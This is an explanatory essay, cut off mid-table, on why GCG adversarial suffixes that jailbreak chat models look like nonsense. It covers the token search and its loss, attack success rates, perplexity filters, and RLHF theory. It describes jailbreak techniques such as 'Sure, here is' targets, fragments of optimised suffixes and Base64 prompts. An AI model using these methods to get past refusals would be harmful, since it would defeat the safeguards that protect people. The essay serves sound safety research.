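# Why adversarial suffixes look like nonsense, and what that shows about safety tuning

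## Adversarial suffixes and the puzzle of their wording

An adversarial suffix is a string that an attacker adds to the end of a request so that a chat model answers it instead of refusing. A program builds the string by changing it piece by piece and keeping the changes that make the model more likely to comply. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, showed that such suffixes work reliably against models trained to refuse harmful requests. Most of the strings read as gibberish, with scraps of words, punctuation and code in no sensible order.

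The gibberish may result from how developers teach models to refuse, or from how the program searches for suffixes. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing something about where a model's refusals come from and how researchers measure the strangeness of a text.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words, characters or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. In English, most tokens are roughly whole words. Text in other languages is split more finely, and *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts 27 tokens in a German title of twelve words. In the book's example of prediction, a model given the phrase "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and very little to "of". To produce text, the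 system picks a token from this distribution, appends it, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It produces both answers and refusals this way. A suffix adds text before the answer, which shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. The pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions poorly. For example, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced another request of the same kind. Supervised fine-tuning, which Jurafsky and Martin also call instruction tuning, corrects this by training the model to imitate example responses. Some of these examples are refusals. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce one in which the model is asked how to obtain someone's social security number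 and declines because doing so without consent is illegal.

The next stage, preference tuning, uses judgements about which of two responses is better. For a question about how to embezzle money, the preferred response points out that embezzlement is a felony and the rejected one starts explaining fake expense reports. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers fit a separate reward model to such judgements and then tune the language model to score well on it. Direct methods such as DPO (direct preference optimisation) skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. Both approaches give the model information that imitation does not, because the rejected response shows what not to produce. Jurafsky and Martin list a fourth stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but its purpose is to improve reasoning.

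"Safety tuning" here means any training after pretraining that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It depends heavily on generalisation, since developers cannot write out every harmful request in advance. Kolter (2023), one of Zou's co-authors, explains in his talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that developers show the model some refusals and rely on it to extend them to harmful content in general. He says this works very well in normal use. However, it does not remove what the model learned in pretraining, and Kolter describes developers as having "plastered over" that knowledge.

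The two refusal examples above are in plain, grammatical English. A request in Latin or in a jumble of symbols may be out-of-distribution for safety tuning, meaning unlike the examples used in that stage of training. The same request may still resemble the pretraining data, which covers a far wider range of material.

### What a suffix does to a request

In the attack that Zou and colleagues describe, the attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix after it. The attacker chooses a target text, usually the opening words of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. A search then swaps tokens in the suffix and keeps the swaps that make the target more probable. Most later studies use the same search, which is called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Making the opening more probable is enough because a model that has begun a compliant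 answer tends to complete it.

A single suffix got Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, to attempt 84% of 100 harmful requests that were not used to find it. Zou and colleagues also tried suffixes on commercial systems that they had not optimised against. GPT-3.5 answered 1.8% of the requests without a suffix, and 86.6% when a request counted as answered if any of several suffixes worked. For GPT-4 the figures were 8.0% and 46.9%, and for Claude 2 they were zero and 2.1%. Success on a model or request that the suffix was not optimised for is called transfer.

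These percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of harmful requests that a model answers under attack, as decided by a judge that each paper specifies. Rates from different papers are hard to compare because the judges differ. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt at the task as a success, using human judgement where necessary, whereas *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) uses a trained classifier that grades each response between 0 and 1. The commercial systems of 2023 are also long out of date. The 2025 paper shows that the search still finds suffixes for somewhat newer open models (Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1), but the suffixes vary a great deal in strength. Most of the 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 worked on at least 2% of the tested instructions, which is a low bar.

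The effect depends on the particular tokens in the suffix, even if no reader can see why. Zou and colleagues ran two older search methods on the same task, with suffixes of the same length, and those suffixes succeeded on 0% and 1% of the unseen requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Zou and colleagues withheld their full suffixes and quoted fragments. One contains the phrase "please reiterate the first sentence by putting Sure", which is close to an instruction and happens to describe the search's goal. Another, "restored into one sentence grammar using proper colon", sounds like an instruction but isn't one. Many are even harder to read. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes attacks hidden in material that Gemini retrieves, such as emails. It prints part of an optimised string that mixes English nouns with a French adverb, an Indonesian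 word and the name of a programming variable.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-tuned model to produce what it would normally refuse. Jailbreaks written by people typically set up a scenario that misleads the model. They take ingenuity to write and may stop working after a small change, but a reader can follow them and form a reasonable guess about why they work. Most adversarial suffixes contain nothing a reader can follow. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) traces refusal to one direction in a model's internal activations, called the refusal direction, whose strength largely determines whether the model refuses. The paper describes the mechanism of effective suffixes as not well understood.

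### Putting a number on strangeness

The usual measure of how odd a text looks to a language model is perplexity. The model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. Multiply these probabilities together, invert the product, and take the nth root, where n is the number of tokens:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

The root corrects for length, since longer texts have smaller total probabilities whatever they contain. Without it, a long sensible paragraph would look stranger than a short piece of nonsense. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* explains perplexity as, in effect, the number of equally likely options at each step. For example, if a model gives three colour words equal chances at every step, its perplexity on any sequence of them is exactly 3.

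As an example, the table compares two ways of continuing "so long and thanks for", the first of which is "all the fish". The probabilities of "all" and "the" come from Jurafsky and Martin, and the other four values are invented for illustration.

| Token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| the | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| fish | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| of | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
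| zebra | 0.00002 | 10.82 |
| }] | 0.0005 | 7.60 |

For "all the fish", the product is about 0.203, its inverse is 4.92, and the cube root is 1.70. The model gives each word a high probability. For "of zebra }]", the product is one in a trillion, its inverse is a trillion, and the cube root is 10,000.

The right-hand column leads to the same result. Its average is 0.53 for the first string and 9.21 for the second, and raising e to those powers gives 1.70 and 10,000. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) defines perplexity in this form. Some papers report the average itself, which is the log perplexity. One reason is that multiplying many small probabilities soon gives a number too small for a computer to store, so programs add logarithms instead. The other is that log perplexity is easier to read on a chart. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) puts the median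 perplexity of GCG suffixes at 29,885, as scored by three models of the Qwen family, and a chart that had to fit that value would compress ordinary prose into a narrow band at the bottom. The natural logarithm of 29,885 is only 10.3. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) plots log perplexity for this sort of comparison, and ordinary optimised suffixes do not overlap with natural prompts.

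Perplexity depends on both the text and the model that scores it, so values from models with different vocabularies are not directly comparable. It is also an average, so a long ordinary request can dilute the effect of a short stretch of nonsense at the end. Some filters score a prompt in short windows for this reason.

A high value also doesn't mean that a text is meaningless. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) compare a sentence of twelve everyday words with a scrambled version, which is far less probable even though it uses the same words. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also score high, according to the Gemini paper, and people write those all the time. "Unnatural input" should therefore mean a token sequence that people would hardly ever write and that a language model also predicts very poorly.

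Low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a prompt is harmless either. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity detector over 3,000 records of readable jailbreak attempts at five thresholds. It flagged none of them, and 346 of the attempts succeeded.

### Two explanations and two questions

In a live demonstration during his 2023 talk, Kolter asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for a tutorial on hot-wiring a car. It refused, as he said it always would. When he repeated the request with a string of disconnected words at the end, ChatGPT wrote the tutorial and added that hot-wiring is illegal. The extra words contained no reason to comply and no threat, and the request itself was still in plain English. The puzzle is why text that means nothing to people can undo a refusal that the plain request triggers so reliably.

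One explanation is that developers tune models almost entirely on natural language, so the models may refuse less reliably when a prompt contains other kinds of text. A search that can use any token would then drift towards gibberish, because refusal is weaker there. Zou and colleagues lean towards this explanation. They observe that most alignment training targets "natural" attacks, the kind people devise by hand, and suspect that automated attacks will defeat it. If they are right, the gibberish shows which kinds of text safety tuning covers poorly.

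The other explanation is that the gibberish comes from the search method. The program scores a candidate suffix only by how probable it makes the target text. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) says the resulting suffixes lack concrete meaning because no part of this objective constrains fluency. The search therefore doesn't favor readable text, however thoroughly developers have tuned the model. If this explanation is right, we can learn very little about the tuning from the gibberish.

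The safety-tuning explanation and the search explanation, which people often treat as rivals, don't answer quite the same question. The safety-tuning explanation tries to explain both why the strings are unnatural and why the model fails when it receives one. The search explanation addresses only the first, in terms of which working strings the search tends to reach. Even if it is entirely correct, it doesn't explain why the model stopped refusing.

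The search might return gibberish from any model, and safety-tuned models might also fail on gibberish because their tuning never covered it. Or the strangeness may have little to do with the failure, and many readable strings would work just as well if the search looked for them. An informal result from Zou and colleagues suggests this. For the requests on which their suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5, one author spent up to thirty seconds each rewording the readable part of the prompt, and the model then complied with nearly all of them. This was one person testing one old model, but the changes that made the difference were in ordinary English.

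Why adversarial suffixes look like nonsense and why they overcome refusal are separate questions, and evidence on one can easily be mistaken for evidence on the other. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) describes gibberish prompts that make LLaMA2-7B produce a harmless encyclopaedia sentence about a moth. There was no refusal to overcome, so weak refusal cannot explain why those prompts were gibberish. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) addresses the second question by testing suffixes, which it calls triggers, on 13 open models. Models with preference tuning were extremely hard to break, even when the search ran directly on them, while models with only supervised fine-tuning were easy to break. A search that ignores readability cannot by itself explain that difference, so something about the models must contribute to it.

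The answer to the second question might lie in pretraining data rather than safety tuning. Kolter suspects that suffixes transfer between models because the models share so much of this data, and he thinks it possible that "these weird random sequences mean something" to a model that has learned from it. He draws on work in computer vision, where image classifiers pick up patterns that help with prediction but are invisible or meaningless to people. He says this is a hypothesis. His demonstration gave a small hint that the string was more than noise to the model, because the tutorial ChatGPT wrote named an author, and the name came from the suffix.

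## Theory: what the token search rewards

GCG improves a suffix by repeatedly estimating which single-token changes would make the target text more probable, testing a sample of them on the model, and keeping the best one. The only part of this process that could favour readable suffixes is the loss, the number that the search minimises.

### The loss

Call the request r, the suffix s, and the tokens of the target text t₁ to tₘ. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target after the request and the suffix:

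L(s) = −log p(t₁, …, tₘ | r, s)

Like log perplexity, the loss adds up the negative logarithm of each target token's probability, but it isn't divided by the number of tokens. Suppose the target is "Sure, here is", and a model that would normally refuse gives its four tokens (the comma is one) invented probabilities of 0.001, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. These contribute 6.91, 0.11, 1.20 and 0.22, so the loss is 8.44. A swap that raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.01 and changes nothing else lowers the loss to 6.14. Most of the loss comes from the first word because that is where an answer and a refusal diverge.

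As Kolter explains, the program supplies the target's own earlier tokens and reads off the probability of the next one. The model doesn't write an answer during this process, and whatever it would write after the target has no effect on the loss.

The target restates the harmful request to prevent the search from favoring suffixes that make the model answer a different one. Zou and colleagues point out that if the target were only the word "Sure", a suffix such as "Nevermind, tell me a joke" would do well, even though the model would then answer the wrong request. The loss therefore constrains the meaning of the answer but not the meaning of the suffix.

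The rules of probability make the omission easy to see. The probability that the model gives to the suffix and the target together splits into two factors:

p(s, t | r) = p(s | r) × p(t | r, s)

The factor p(s | r) measures how natural the suffix is as a continuation of the request, and perplexity summarises it. GCG leaves this factor out and maximises only p(t | r, s). A twenty-token suffix with a perplexity of 30 has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. One with a perplexity of 30,000, roughly the median that *Logit-Gap Steering* gives for GCG suffixes, has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰. If both make the target equally probable, GCG gives them the same loss.

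Researchers who use GCG for different purposes explain its nonsense output the same way. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, use it to find inputs that strongly activate a chosen feature inside the model Gemma 2 2B, a task with no refusal to overcome. They still get mixtures of languages, scripts, punctuation and word fragments, which they attribute to the lack of any constraint on token sequences. Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, adapt GCG to make sentences harder to translate, and they also say that nothing in GCG rewards grammatical text. Their case is less clear-cut because nonsense is itself hard to translate, so their objective rewards gibberish, whereas the loss of Zou and colleagues neither rewards nor penalizes it.

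### From the gradient to a swap

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a suffix of twenty positions, there are about 640,000 ways to change a single token. Running the model on all of them to find the best would be far too slow to repeat at every step, so GCG uses the gradient to narrow them down.

Inside the model, each token corresponds to a list of 32,000 numbers that are all zero except for a one in that token's place. The program treats these numbers as if they could vary smoothly and calculates how the loss would respond to a slight increase in each. That is the gradient, and a single backward calculation through the model gives it for every token at every position. If the current token at some position is a, the estimated effect of replacing it with b is

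ΔL ≈ g_b − g_a

where g_a and g_b are the gradient values for the two tokens. Since g_a is the same for every candidate at that position, the program can simply rank the candidates by g_b. The most negative values promise the largest drop in loss.

The estimates are poor. A gradient describes how the loss responds to a small step toward a new token, but a swap replaces the whole token, and the loss may curve sharply in between. In an attack on text retrieval that used the same kind of estimate, *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) found that the gradient ranked the best swap first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG's helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across the gradient ranks they sampled, although the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement.

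GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens for each position. It then takes a random sample from the shortlists, runs the model on each resulting string, and calculates the true loss. The string with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix, and the cycle repeats with a new gradient. An older search called AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and compares replacements only there, whereas GCG compares them across all positions. Zou and colleagues call this change seemingly minor, but it made a large difference to their results.

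To find one suffix that works on many requests, the program adds up the losses for all of them, and it can do the same across several models. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding another only when the suffix worked on those already included. The procedure is otherwise the same, and it still doesn't measure whether the suffix reads well.

### Counting the strings

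A search that ignores readability is unlikely to return readable text, because readable strings are extremely rare. Twenty positions with 32,000 possible tokens in each give 32,000²⁰ strings, or about 10⁹⁰. If fluent text allows about 30 reasonable continuations at each position, which is roughly what a perplexity of 30 means, there are 30²⁰ fluent strings, or about 10³⁰, and their share of the total is near 10⁻⁶⁰. The figure of 30 is a guess, but even with 300 continuations per position, the share would be only about 10⁻⁴¹.

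What GCG returns depends on which strings work, so the success rates of the two groups matter as well. If a fraction f of the fluent strings and a fraction g of the unreadable ones work, there are about f × 10³⁰ fluent solutions and g × 10⁹⁰ unreadable ones. The fluent solutions outnumber the unreadable ones only if f is more than 10⁶⁰ times as large as g. Even if every fluent string worked and only one in 10⁵⁰ of the unreadable strings did, the unreadable solutions would outnumber the fluent ones by ten billion to one.

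The value of g is unknown, but there is some evidence that unreadable solutions have many close variants that also work. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used a variant of GCG to make 208 ten-token prompts that each caused Pythia-6.9B to produce a particular harmless text. They removed the unnecessary tokens, then tried 10,000 common tokens in each remaining position. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the output unchanged. The average was 302.8 substitutes and the median was 15, so a minority of very replaceable tokens raises the average. Multiplying these numbers wouldn't give a count of the working strings, because the experiment changed one token at a time. On the other hand, reproducing a text word for word is a stricter test than getting a model to start complying.

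An earlier study, *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), suggested that tokens in optimised prompts were harder to replace. According to Rakotonirina and colleagues, it replaced tokens with one fixed placeholder and found a strong effect. The results are compatible, because a token may have hundreds of workable substitutes even if the placeholder is not one of them.

Another source of gibberish is padding, which accounts for some of the strangest-looking tokens in these prompts. GCG fixes the length of the string in advance, so it has to fill every position even when a shorter string would do. Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten 73.2% of their prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens out of ten. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar items made up 46.6% of the tokens they removed but 24.1% of those they kept.

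The counting argument has two weak points. First, GCG doesn't sample strings uniformly, so the strings it returns need not resemble the space as a whole. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) reports that optimised prompts consist mainly of punctuation and nouns that are relatively rare in the training data, rather than a random sample of the vocabulary. Second, the gradient is also biased. Cardoso and colleagues found that it overrated certain common tokens and underrated others, mostly punctuation and formatting, that did reduce the loss.

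The other weak point is that fluent strings may succeed far more often than the rest. Language models respond to English, and an attacker can use an English suffix to ask for what they want. Zou and colleagues tried adding a plain instruction to begin with "Sure here's". GPT-3.5 then answered 5.7% of the harmful requests and GPT-4 answered 13.1%, about four and five percentage points more, respectively, than without it. These gains are small, but they came from a string someone wrote in a few seconds, and there is no reason to expect as much from twenty random tokens. Searches on harmless tasks give mixed evidence. Adding a term that rewards fluency made results worse for Cardoso and colleagues and in *Prompts have evil twins*, but improved accuracy in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022).

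Fluency probably doesn't give an advantage of 10⁶⁰, but it could, because g might be extremely small. The case for expecting gibberish is therefore stronger if we also consider how the search moves.

### One token at a time

GCG starts from an arbitrary string and changes one token per step. In Kolter's account, the starting suffix is a row of exclamation marks. Turning this row into a sentence would require replacing nearly every token, and the string would be part sentence and part punctuation for most of the search. Because GCG compares candidates only by loss, it would keep a partial sentence only if that string had a lower loss than the other candidates at that step.

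Partial sentences are bad at lowering the loss, because half an instruction usually lowers it by much less than half as much as the whole instruction does. The table compares two routes in a toy example with three tokens and invented losses. One route builds a readable phrase, and the other picks whichever token gives the lowest loss at each step.

| Swaps made | Building a phrase | Loss | Taking the lowest loss | Loss |
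|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ! ! ! | 8.4 | ! ! ! | 8.4 |
| 1 | start ! ! | 8.6 | ! ! Sure | 7.1 |
| 2 | start with ! | 8.5 | ! colon Sure | 6.2 |
| 3 | start with Sure | 5.0 | teil colon Sure | 5.6 |

"Start with Sure" has the lowest loss in the table, but its first two words don't lower the loss until the third is in place. The search instead arrives at "teil colon Sure", which is two swaps away from the readable phrase. Either swap on its own might raise the loss. If both do, and no other single swap lowers it, the search has reached a local minimum, a string that it can't improve by changing one token even though better strings exist. Testing pairs of swaps would help in this example, but a twenty-token suffix has about 200 billion of them, compared with 640,000 single swaps.

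GCG doesn't require every step to lower the loss. The published algorithm moves to the best string in the current sample even if that string is slightly worse than the one it replaces, so the search can escape a shallow minimum. But nothing steers it toward grammatical text. Once most of a suffix is gibberish, no single swap can make it fluent, and the loss doesn't reward swaps for bringing it closer to fluency.

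Starting from a proper sentence isn't enough to keep the suffix fluent. If about 30 tokens would fit at each position, at most 600 of the 640,000 possible swaps keep a twenty-token sentence fluent. That is about one in a thousand, and the true number is lower because a new word also has to fit the words after it. Unless the fluent swaps happen to be the ones that lower the loss, the sentence soon turns into nonsense. Kalikman and colleagues start from real text because it is easier to keep text grammatical than to make it grammatical from scratch, but they still need to add constraints on fluency.

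Experiments by Cardoso and colleagues confirm that GCG's result depends heavily on the random choices made during the search. They ran the search several times from identical starting prompts, and the gap between the best and worst run was typically a fifth of the strongest activation found in a large collection of ordinary text. They also compared a starting prompt written by a language model with one made of random tokens, and the model-written prompt did better in 62% of cases. This is weak evidence for fluent starts in general, because they tested only one prompt of each kind and had picked the two that gave the best and worst results of six in an earlier run.

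### Fragments that make sense

Some suffixes contain scraps of readable English, such as the one about "putting Sure", which would be very hard to explain if the search ignored meaning altogether. Kolter mentions another phrase that came up repeatedly, "now write oppositely". People had already found by hand that a model will sometimes comply with a harmful request if the prompt also asks it to write the opposite afterwards.

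Chance can't explain this rediscovery, because any given three-token phrase would appear in fewer than one in a trillion twenty-token suffixes drawn uniformly at random. Kolter takes it as a hint that the space of useful strings may be smaller than it looks, which would help anyone defending a model. The rediscovery also qualifies the claim that the loss doesn't reward meaning. The loss contains no term for meaning, but a chat model has learned to follow instructions, so words that ask for the target can make the target more probable. The search keeps those words because they lower the loss. Since the loss doesn't reward readability, the result is a recognisable phrase surrounded by nonsense.

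Zou and colleagues say that suffixes tend to have more of this structure when they optimise over several requests and several models at once. They describe the observation as anecdotal, but one would expect it when the losses are added together. An English instruction to say "Sure" can lower the loss for every model because they can all process English, whereas a token that exploits an oddity of one model lowers only that model's loss. Rakotonirina and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the optimised prompts that transferred best between models contained a larger proportion of English words.

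In their own experiments on Pythia, the optimised prompts were only partly meaningful. Some tokens had only a few substitutes, often related words such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Others were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. The last token was almost impossible to change, and it usually formed a natural pair with the first word of the output. The researchers also read each prompt with its output and marked the tokens they thought important. Those tokens had a median of 2 substitutes, against 15 for the tokens they thought replaceable, so the prompts were less opaque to a careful reader than they first appeared. The finding about the last token may not apply to adversarial suffixes, because a chat system inserts markers between the end of the user's message and the start of the answer.

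### Why attacks on images look different

Research on adversarial attacks began largely with image classifiers. An attacker changes the pixels of a photograph so slightly that people see the same picture, but a classifier that had labelled it correctly now gets it wrong. The change itself usually looks like meaningless noise to a person. Adversarial suffixes are somewhat more interpretable, as Zou and colleagues note, probably because they are built from words and pieces of words, whereas a single pixel has no meaning.

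Pixel values vary smoothly, so an attacker can alter an image in tiny steps by following the gradient. An attacker can do something similar with a language model by adjusting embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts its tokens. Zou and colleagues found such attacks relatively easy to construct, but the resulting embeddings correspond to no actual tokens, so nobody can type them into a chat window. A search restricted to real tokens has to jump from one string to another.

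Readers can see when a word has been changed, so text has no equivalent of the invisible pixel changes used to attack image classifiers. Earlier attacks on text classifiers therefore allowed only changes that preserved the meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms, because mislabeling junk isn't an interesting mistake. Attacks on chat models don't need this restriction. No addition to a harmful request is supposed to make the model answer it, so any string that does is a successful attack, however odd it looks. Zou and colleagues suspect that the earlier focus on preserving meaning is partly why nobody had published attacks like theirs sooner. GCG has no rule that keeps a suffix looking like language, whereas image attacks limit pixel changes so that the altered photograph still looks like a photograph.

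### What the theory predicts

If a developer's safety tuning generalised equally well to all kinds of text, a readable suffix and an unreadable one would have the same tiny chance of getting past the model's refusal, so f would equal g. Unreadable solutions would still outnumber readable ones by about 10⁶⁰ to one, so a search that started from a row of exclamation marks and changed one token at a time would almost certainly end in gibberish, as attackers see now. This assumes that some strings work. If none did, GCG would still produce gibberish, but the model would keep refusing.

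Suppose instead that refusal is weaker on unnatural text, as the safety-tuning explanation holds. Then g is larger, and there are even more unreadable solutions. But unreadable strings already made up nearly 100% of the solutions, so the suffixes would look no different. We therefore can't tell from their appearance which of these two models we have. To find out, we need to measure f and g more directly, for instance by searching for readable strings and seeing how often they work.

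The theory that the gibberish comes mainly from the search method would be wrong if unconstrained searches usually returned readable prompts when there was no refusal to overcome, and returned gibberish only against safety-tuned models.

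## Theory: what preference training leaves unconstrained

Whether refusal is weaker on unnatural text depends partly on what developers optimise when they tune a model. In RLHF, they optimise an average over a set of training prompts. A short derivation shows exactly how a model that maximises this average would respond to those prompts, but it does not determine the response to any other prompt, including almost any prompt that ends in an adversarial suffix.

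### The objective and its optimum

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure for preference training. It starts with a reference model, π_ref, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. Annotators choose between pairs of its responses, and developers use these choices to fit a reward model that gives each response y to a prompt x a score, R(x, y). Developers usually assume that the chance that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between the two scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the common formula for this chance, annotators prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 98% of the time when it is 4.

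Developers then tune a copy of the reference model, π, to maximise

J(π) = average over x in D of [ E(R(x, y)) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

D is the set of training prompts, and E(R(x, y)) is the average reward of the responses that π generates for x. The KL divergence measures how far π is from the reference model, π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses, and it is zero only if the two models give every response the same probability. The number β sets how heavily this divergence counts against reward.

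For a single prompt, the part in brackets is a sum over all possible responses:

Σ π(y|x) [ R(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Since R equals β log exp(R/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y|x) log[ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) ) ]

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z(x), fixes that:

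π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The sum now equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Tuning can't change Z(x), which depends only on the reference model and the reward. The sum is therefore largest when KL(π ‖ π*) is zero, which happens only when π = π*. So the ideal tuned model is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(R/β), then rescaled to sum to 1.

### The Bayesian reading

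Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is Bayes' rule. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales. Here the reference model is the prior and exp(R/β) represents the evidence. Suppose β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(R) is that probability, and π* is the distribution of texts the reference model would write, given that they are inoffensive.

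On this reading, RLHF selects from what the reference model already does rather than adding new behaviour. This also explains why RLHF needs a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the optimal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, and Korbak and colleagues cite studies of translation, summarisation and dialogue in which maximising reward made the output less fluent and less varied. The mathematics is uncontroversial. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of the same proof for an agent's sequence of steps.

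*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) discusses the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", which holds that a model after RLHF is still a predictor of text and behaves as if someone had conditioned it on some fact about the text it is predicting. If that fact were "a careful assistant wrote this", the model might refuse harmful requests however they were worded, because a careful assistant would presumably not start helping with a crime just because the request ended in gibberish.

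The equivalence with Bayesian updating holds for a model that has reached the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice, compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance. A more important doubt about the hypothesis is which condition the training produces. "The writer declines harmful requests" and "the writer declines harmful requests made in ordinary prose" predict the same behaviour on every prompt in ordinary prose, so the reward can't distinguish between them if D contains only such prompts.

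### Where the guarantee stops

J(π) is an average over D, so responses to prompts outside D don't affect it. Two models that respond identically to every training prompt therefore get the same score, even if one refuses harmful requests that end in gibberish and the other answers them all. The KL penalty doesn't distinguish them either, because it is calculated on the same prompts.

Korbak and colleagues leave prompts out of their version and treat the model as one distribution over whole texts. This simplification is reasonable for their purpose, but it makes the result look more general than it is for a chat model, where users can write any prompt.

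The reward model has the same limitation. Developers fit it to a fixed set of comparisons, so its score for a response to any other prompt is an extrapolation. Rafailov and colleagues say that the KL penalty keeps the tuned model close to the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. The penalty does this for responses, by discouraging the model from writing things that the reference model would not, but it has no effect on the prompts an attacker writes. Korbak and colleagues add that reward models are themselves vulnerable to adversarial examples. DPO has no separate reward model, but its loss is still an average over a dataset of prompts and response pairs.

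Refusal may still extend outside D. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on some prompts changes its behaviour on others, and developers rely on this for ordinary requests too. A prompt with an adversarial suffix also partly resembles the training data, because most of it may be a request in plain English. How far refusal extends depends on how the network generalises, which has to be determined by experiment.

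Zou and colleagues remark that alignment training concentrates on "natural" attacks. This is a claim about what D contains, and it doesn't settle how models generalise from D. They leave open whether more of the standard training would solve part of the problem. The suffixes worked less well on GPT-4 and Claude 2 than on GPT-3.5, which suggests that it might, but they warn against reading much into this. They had optimised the suffixes on Vicuna models, which were trained on ChatGPT's responses, so GPT-3.5 may have been an unusually easy target.

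### A toy example

Suppose there are only two possible responses to a harmful request, refusing and complying, and the reference model complies 70% of the time. Let β be 1 and the reward for refusing be 4 higher than the reward for complying. Only this difference matters because, as Rafailov and colleagues show, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the optimum unchanged.

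The odds of compliance start at 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. The optimum multiplies them by exp(−4), or 0.018, giving odds of 0.043 and a compliance rate of about 4%. If the margin were only 1, the odds would be 2.33 × 0.368 = 0.86, and the model would comply about 46% of the time.

In logarithms, the calculation is a subtraction:

log-odds of complying (tuned) = log-odds of complying (reference) − margin/β

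This equation can also describe a model's behaviour on prompts outside D. If we measure how often the tuned and reference models comply with the same prompt, we can solve for the margin. This effective margin measures how much refusal the tuning has added for that prompt, regardless of what the reward model's scores would have been. A model whose safety tuning generalised perfectly would have the same effective margin on gibberish as on prose.

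According to the equation, a suffix can succeed either by reducing the effective margin or by leaving the margin unchanged and making the reference model far more likely to comply. The table shows both, with invented numbers and β = 1.

| Effective margin | Compliance if the reference model complies 70% of the time | Compliance if the reference model complies 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 47% |
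| 2 | 24% | 87% |
| 1 | 46% | 95% |
| 0 | 70% | 98% |

A model that complies with 46% of attacked requests might have lost most of its margin, while another that complies with 47% might have lost none. The safety-tuning explanation fits the first model. In the second, the suffix steers a text predictor toward an answer, and tuning is just as strong as it was on ordinary requests.

### Mismatched generalisation and competing objectives

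*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails, which roughly match the two ways of changing the outcome in the toy example.

Mismatched generalisation occurs when pretraining lets a model understand a kind of prompt that safety training never covered. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, which turns any text into a string of letters and digits. Large models learn to read Base64 from the web, but they think safety training probably contains nothing so unnatural. In the toy example, this lack of coverage would reduce the effective margin.

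Competing objectives are training goals that can conflict. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these goals against each other. For example, the prompt may tell the model to begin with a cheerful agreement. The instruction is harmless, but refusals rarely follow cheerful agreements in the pretraining data. The tendency to comply comes from the reference model, and the KL penalty preserves it. Wei and colleagues conclude that the RLHF objective has a built-in trade-off between safety and pretraining.

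They tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered harmful, and judged the responses by hand. The table gives the share of requests each model answered.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Request in Base64, reply in plain text | 9% | 0% |
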